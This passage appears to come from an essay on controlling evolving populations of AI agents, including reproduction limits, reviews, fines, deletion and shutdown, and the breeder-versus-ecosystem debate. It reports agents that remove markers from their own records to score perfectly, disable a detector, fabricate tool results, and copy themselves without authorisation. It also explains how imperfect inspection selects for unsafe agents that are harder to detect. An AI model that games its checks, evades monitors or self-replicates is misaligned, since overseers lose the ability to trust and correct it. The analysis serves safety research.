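The payment record shows exactly what each agent earned, but judged by earnings, the fake checker would be one of the most valuable agents in the population.

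Hyland and colleagues also point out that people have long regulated markets but have little experience steering large neural networks. Hammond and colleagues likewise recommend learning from financial regulation. Experience with regulating markets applies wherever agents trade, whatever they inherit, and it includes well-known failures. Hyland and colleagues mention collusion, participants who create false identities, and regulators who come to serve the businesses they oversee.

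Some of the usual tools would work differently, though. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. A firm that expects to trade next year may change its behaviour after being fined, but an agent with a fixed prompt and no memory can't. A fine then affects the population only by changing which agents survive and reproduce.

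## Controlling who reproduces and what is selected

A fine can change which agents reproduce only because people wrote the program that copies and deletes them. The same people can stop or limit reproduction, check each new agent, change the score that determines which agents reproduce, or remove agents afterwards. Researchers have used several of these controls to run experiments or repair single agents, but have rarely tested them as safeguards in a population of competing agents.

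### Freezing the population

When Qi and colleagues freeze Economy of Minds to measure its performance, the program copies the trained population separately for each question, so nothing that happens on one question affects another. Inspectors could use the same step to keep a population unchanged while they test it, and designers could then deploy that exact population.

Freezing a population preserves any traits that selection has already spread. It also stops the losses and rent that might have bankrupted a bad agent, so a parasite can stay in the population indefinitely.

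Designers also have to freeze everything that affects behaviour. A population with fixed prompts could still drift if its agents kept notes or shared a folder of documents, as the agent in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment did. Replacing the shared model with a newer version would change every agent at once.

But a frozen population stops improving. Designers could let a second copy evolve offline and release a frozen version of it every month, as companies do with other software. Inspectors would then have time to examine each version, but the agents users received would be out of date by at least the length of the inspection.

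### Limiting copies and resources

Economy of Minds has a maximum population size, and births stop when the population reaches it. This limits the resources needed to run the system but doesn't slow a takeover, because the replicator equation describes shares of the population, whatever its size.

A limit on each lineage's share of the population would be more useful. In the earlier harm-rate example, the harmful variant grew to 94% of the population and raised the average harm rate to 9.4%. If each lineage were limited to 10%, and the variant stayed in one lineage, the average could not exceed 1.9%. The limit would also hold back useful lineages.

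It would also leave two gaps. An agent that wins most of the auctions can have a large influence without being copied, so designers would also need to limit how many turns each agent gets. And the same harmful instruction can appear in several lineages because they share a model that tends to produce it or because they pool their experience, as Weng and colleagues' agents do.

Designers can also limit what agents can reach. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to other systems. A sandbox reduces the harm agents can do outside it, but it doesn't determine which agents succeed inside. The agent that removed the markers from its own record got a perfect score without leaving the sandbox.

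### Approving each inherited change

Reviewers could examine every new agent before it joins the population, and they wouldn't have to catch every bad one. The harmful variant in the earlier example leaves 1.2 copies for each one an ordinary agent leaves. If reviewers block a fraction d of its offspring, it leaves 1.2 × (1 − d), which is less than 1 when d is more than one sixth. Reviewers who catch 20% of the harmful offspring can therefore make the variant decline.

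This works only if reviewers are equally likely to catch each harmful offspring. Suppose they catch 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the hard-to-detect ones. The conspicuous form then leaves 0.24 copies on average and quickly disappears, but the hard-to-detect form leaves 1.08, so its share doubles about every nine generations while it is rare. The reviewers' overall success rate might look excellent at first, because most of the harmful offspring would be conspicuous.

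The time needed to review new agents depends on the size of the population. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market with a charge per token, about two new prompts appeared per round, which one person could easily read. If a population of 1,000 replaced half its members each generation, spending ten minutes reviewing each new agent would take about 83 hours per generation.

Software could do most of the checking. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on every changed component before it goes live, and requiring human review of any attempt to change basic goals or safety constraints. They did not test this procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's automatic check on new agents is much narrower because it does not cover safety.

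### Keeping lineage records

If inspectors find a fault in one agent, they can use a record of its ancestors and descendants to work out where else to look. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agent systems keep such records for prompts, memories, tools, reward models and settings. They also want developers to sign each variant digitally and to be able to revoke it. Their letter includes no data on how well this would work.

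The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a lineage record automatically, because no agent leaves its archive. Zhang and colleagues could trace the agent with the perfect score through its two modifications and see that it had removed the markers. The record helped them diagnose the problem but didn't stop the program from awarding the score.

Records of descent also miss other ways that agents can come to share an instruction. An instruction that passes between lineages through pooled experience has no single line of ancestors, and a model may write the same bad instruction for two unrelated agents.

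Records make it possible to undo a change, and Shao and colleagues recommend keeping saved versions that have passed safety checks. Going back to a saved version doesn't help if the fault is older than the version. A restored agent may also no longer work with the agents around it. For example, if agent B's wake-up condition has changed to match agent A's newer reports, restoring the old A could leave B inactive. And if the payment rule stays the same, selection may produce the same fault again.

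### Adding safety to the score

Designers can subtract a penalty for harm from the score that decides which agents reproduce. Pilgrim and colleagues used a similar penalty, a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. It worked well, but in their case the program could check every sum.

Penalties must be larger when the program misses some of the harm. Suppose an ordinary agent earns 1 unit per task and causes harm in 1% of tasks, while a harmful agent earns 1.2 units and causes harm in 10%. If the program detects all harm, a fine of just over 2.2 units cancels the harmful agent's advantage. If it detects one case in ten, the fine must exceed 22 units.

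An agent can reduce its fines by doing less harm or by being harder to detect, so fines select for both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one lineage fabricated fewer tool results and another disabled the detector.

Using specialist agents also raises the question of which agent to fine. In Economy of Minds, the agent that acted last receives the reward for the final answer, so it would also bear any fine on that answer. In the earlier two-step example, suppose A leaks a client's record while preparing the state for B, and the program deducts 30 from B's reward of 50. B receives 20, which only covers the 20 it paid A, so rent eventually bankrupts it, while A still earns its profit of 10.

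A version of A that didn't leak would earn no more than one that did, because B bids the same amount whichever version acted before it. The fine could favour the version that didn't leak only if B's wake-up condition kept B from acting after a leak. Otherwise, the program would have to identify the agent responsible and fine it directly, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

### Rewarding teams and testing the whole population

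Rewarding a whole team for a safe result avoids having to find which member caused a bad one. But every member benefits if the team breaks a rule undetected, so team rewards can favour groups that hide violations together. The evidence for team selection comes from animals that breeders chose for traits they could count, such as survival and egg numbers, so it doesn't show how the method would work for a fault they couldn't see.

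Whatever rewards they use, designers can freeze the complete population and test it on whole tasks, including the interactions that tests of single agents leave out. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that such tests can rule out rare disasters. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they write that testing of increasingly complex evolving systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers can judge the systems only by their behaviour.

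If a population completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, designers can be 95% confident that it fails seriously on fewer than one task in 1,000. To be equally confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million, they would need about three million tasks without a serious failure. Both figures assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and designers would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

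What designers do after a failed test also matters. Suppose half of all newly evolved populations are unsafe and a test catches 90% of those. About 9% of the populations that pass will be unsafe. If designers discard every failed population and start again from the original agents, the figure stays at 9%. If they keep evolving a failed population until it passes, they are selecting for the ability to pass, and the figure may rise.

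### What grows back after a deletion

Deleting a bad agent also leaves its work to the survivors. If that work is still available, they can earn more from it, and the program copies them. In the earlier example of ten agents and 100 jobs, seven filings agents earned 10 units each. If inspectors deleted six of them, the remaining one would receive all 70 filings jobs and earn 70 units, making it the richest agent. Its descendants would soon refill the niche.

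As in the earlier inspection example, agents that are hard to detect will be overrepresented among the survivors. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on an earlier paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, compares this to antibiotic resistance. Imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help organisms escape that control.

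The table shows what happens when inspectors catch 80% of conspicuous unsafe agents and 10% of hard-to-detect ones, and the program then refills all 1,000 places by copying the survivors in proportion to their numbers. In one case, every agent starts out unsafe. In the other, half are safe and just as good at earning rewards as the unsafe ones.

| After round | All unsafe at start: unsafe agents | Hard to detect | Half safe at start: unsafe agents | Hard to detect |
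|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 333 | 213 | 71 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 692 | 105 | 73 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 910 | 74 | 67 |

Without safe competitors, three rounds of deletion leave as many unsafe agents as before and make most of them hard to detect, whereas deletion removes 85% of the unsafe agents when safe competitors are present. Designers should therefore have safe replacements ready before deleting any agents. If the hard-to-detect unsafe agents also had the 20% advantage from the earlier example, they would keep spreading, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1.

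Designers can also choose where replacements come from. When the population in Economy of Minds falls below its minimum size, the program adds variations on the original templates, regardless of which agents have survived. If the designers tested those templates thoroughly, this would stop hidden faults from spreading to the replacements. But the population would lose some of what it had learned, and the same payments could produce the same faults in the new lineages.

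### Shutdown when several specialists can do the same job

Late in training, the finance population had about five to eight agents of each successful type. If inspectors deleted the filings agent with the highest bid, the next-highest bidder would take its turns, and users might not notice any change. Spare specialists make a system more reliable, but they also mean that stopping one agent may not stop what it was doing.

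People who want to shut something down have to decide what should stop:

| What should stop | How to stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Delete it | Other agents that can do the same job |
| A lineage | Use the records to delete all its members | Unrelated agents with the same tool |
| An activity | Withdraw the tool or permission it needs | Agents that can get the same result another way |
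| The whole population | Stop the program that runs the auctions | Anything the agents have started on other systems |

Withdrawing a tool is usually more dependable than deleting agents one by one. If each deletion has a 99% chance of working and the failures are independent, the chance that all eight agents in a group stop is 92%, and with 50 agents it is 61%. Revoking access to a filings database stops every copy of a filings agent from using it. But an agent with web search might find the same filings on a company's website.

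Qi and colleagues object to central planners partly because each is a "single point of failure", but such a point also gives people a place to stop the system. Economy of Minds still has one, since no agent acts unless the auction program calls the model. A population that ran on many computers with no common program would be harder to break or turn off.

Rana and Singh recommend shutdown tests, planned in advance, to check whether a system accepts correction under unfamiliar conditions. In a population of redundant specialists, the test should measure whether the activity stops, because checking only one agent would miss a substitute that takes over a few steps later.

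### How much safety the tested fixes restored

Shao and colleagues tested simple remedies for the agents that had become less safe while improving themselves. For memory, they used the instruction mentioned earlier, to treat notes only as references. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the step that selects among several answers. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

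| What changed and what they measured | Before | After self-improvement | With the fix | Share of the lost safety restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memory: choices that put high ratings above users' or owners' interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
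| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

The fixes restored between a fifth and two fifths of the lost safety. They consisted of only a sentence or two of instructions, so designers might be able to restore more with greater effort.

More training did not fully restore safety either. After a model had trained itself on tasks it invented, it gave safe answers to 59.5% of harmful requests. An extra round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below the model's original level.

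Instructions helped more when agents had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular projects. One model initially refused 7.3% of these projects and another refused 2.7%. When the researchers told the models to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, both refused about 69%. The test included no harmless projects, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject useful software.

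All of these remedies acted on single systems without competing lineages. In an evolving population, a safety instruction in an agent's prompt would undergo rewriting and selection like the rest of the text. If it slowed the agent or reduced its reward, descendants without it would spread. Designers could avoid this by keeping the instruction out of the text that offspring inherit and having the program add it each time it calls the model.

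### Breeders and ecosystems

These controls all depend on people remaining in charge of copying. In an April 2026 paper in the journal *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry started a dispute about how secure that position is. The paper is about "evolvable AI", in which a system's parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the breeder scenarios described in its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's main recommendation is that reproduction stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

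The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already made a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), between domesticated AI and AI that has "gone feral". They agree that superintelligent systems competing and reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current AI is not close to that state. *PNAS* published a shorter version of that essay in July 2026 as "Domesticated, not feral".

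Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving towards an ecosystem because its agents explore open-endedly and improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that people control reproduction, but the agent that disabled its detector shows that they can control both the test and the copying and still favour something they didn't want.

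Keeping a population in a laboratory limits where it can spread but doesn't determine what succeeds in it, so a laboratory population can also belong partly to each category. In Economy of Minds, people choose the outside reward and a program they wrote does all the copying, as in a breeder scenario. But agents also earn money from one another, and the designers don't decide who pays whom. The fake checker from the earlier example would get rich in a niche that other agents created. Tierra was further from a breeder scenario, because Thomas Ray controlled the computer but set the programs no task.

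Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want to turn it into thresholds that regulators can measure. They would ask whether a system can create new instances, pass on prompts or other traits, vary them, select among them, and act on its environment through tools. The finance version of Economy of Minds has all five properties, even though people control its copying. An inspector could therefore use the list to find systems that evolve, but not to determine who controls their evolution. Rana and Singh's proposed limits address that control more directly by forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing by themselves or to deploy themselves without supervision.

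Those limits matter because central control works only if agents can't copy themselves in other ways. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in computers. Müller and colleagues say this behaviour did not evolve, but could allow a shift to an ecosystem. The finance agents have only search and reading tools, but a population of coding agents with access to servers would need much stronger barriers to copying.

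Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, since each imperfect attempt would favour the systems that survived it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no lasting victory for either side. Unlike antivirus companies, designers of a laboratory population can pause every agent, restore an earlier version and test a change offline, but only while they control all the copies.

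### Whether selection by people tames

Boudry's case for domestication is that companies, regulators and customers all want helpful, obedient AI, and that developers retrain models when they misbehave. He adds that, over several decades, chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

Müller and colleagues answer that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect people's ability to control the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. The chess comparison is weak here because a chess program only outputs moves, and better moves give it no new way to influence its developers. An agent that writes reports for graders and other agents, however, can gain influence by becoming more persuasive.

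The pressures Boudry describes also act mainly on the shared model and the finished product. In a population like Economy of Minds, customers never choose among the sub-agents. Which sub-agents survive depends on the final reward and on payments from other agents. The shared model's safety training may make all of them more cooperative, but selection among the prompts doesn't separately favor obedience unless designers add it to the score.

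Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives another reason to doubt that AI systems have selfish aims. In biology, deception means sending false information that helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth can deceive without knowing it, because its markings affect how many descendants it leaves. Boudry argues that a language model has no comparable stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

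Members of an evolving population do have such a stake. If a false report earns an agent money and the program copies rich agents, the report affects how many descendants the agent has. This could be deception by Boudry's own definition, even if the agent did not intend to deceive. For a Darwinian account, he requires evidence that deceptive agents have outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on. Experiments with competing agents have come close to showing this, but not in a population of specialists.

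Boudry also expects a desire for dominance to appear only if someone programs it or after thousands of generations of blind selection. Pilgrim and colleagues' populations changed greatly in 25 rounds, but the habit that spread was giving short, wrong answers. Even if Boudry is right, designers would still have to deal with parasites, lost safeguards and exploited scores, which can all arise without a desire for dominance.

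The two sides disagree less than they seem to about testing by behaviour alone. Boudry concedes that people will probably be unable to understand how advanced AI works and that this carries some risk, but he points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, breeding by visible results can go wrong even when people control every mating. In the quail experiment, people controlled the breeding of both lines, and which line gained weight depended on what they chose to measure.

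### Competition between developers

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an influential argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. According to Boudry, Hendrycks holds that competition among AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. People still make the decisions, but a company that chooses a slower or more cautious design may lose to one that doesn't.

Müller and colleagues extend this concern to what happens after release. Even if the original developer selects for docility, other companies may select for engagement, attackers may select for offensive ability, and markets may reward early release over safety. When models are freely available, many people can copy and modify them, so no single party controls how they are bred.

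Boudry compares this to the breeding of dogs and medieval crops, in which thousands of people made separate choices. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will develop the same dangerous traits. If someone breeds a harmful system on purpose, Boudry blames that person's intentions, as with tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes. Knowing that someone intended the harm is useful for the law, which can punish that person. It is less useful to an inspector, who has to find the harmful agents whatever produced them.

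He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has improved alignment, since newer models do better on alignment tests. Those results are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But if developers use similar tests to choose which models to release, scores could improve faster than behaviour outside the tests.

An experiment on one laboratory's population can't settle this dispute, because competition between companies can affect the sub-agents only through their designers' choices. Freezing delays improvements, reviewers cost money, and a penalty for harm may lower the performance score that customers compare. A company under pressure could shorten the tests or reduce the penalty while keeping complete control over copying. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow several developers over time and record how much inspection each population received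 before release and which safeguards the developers removed when a rival moved ahead.
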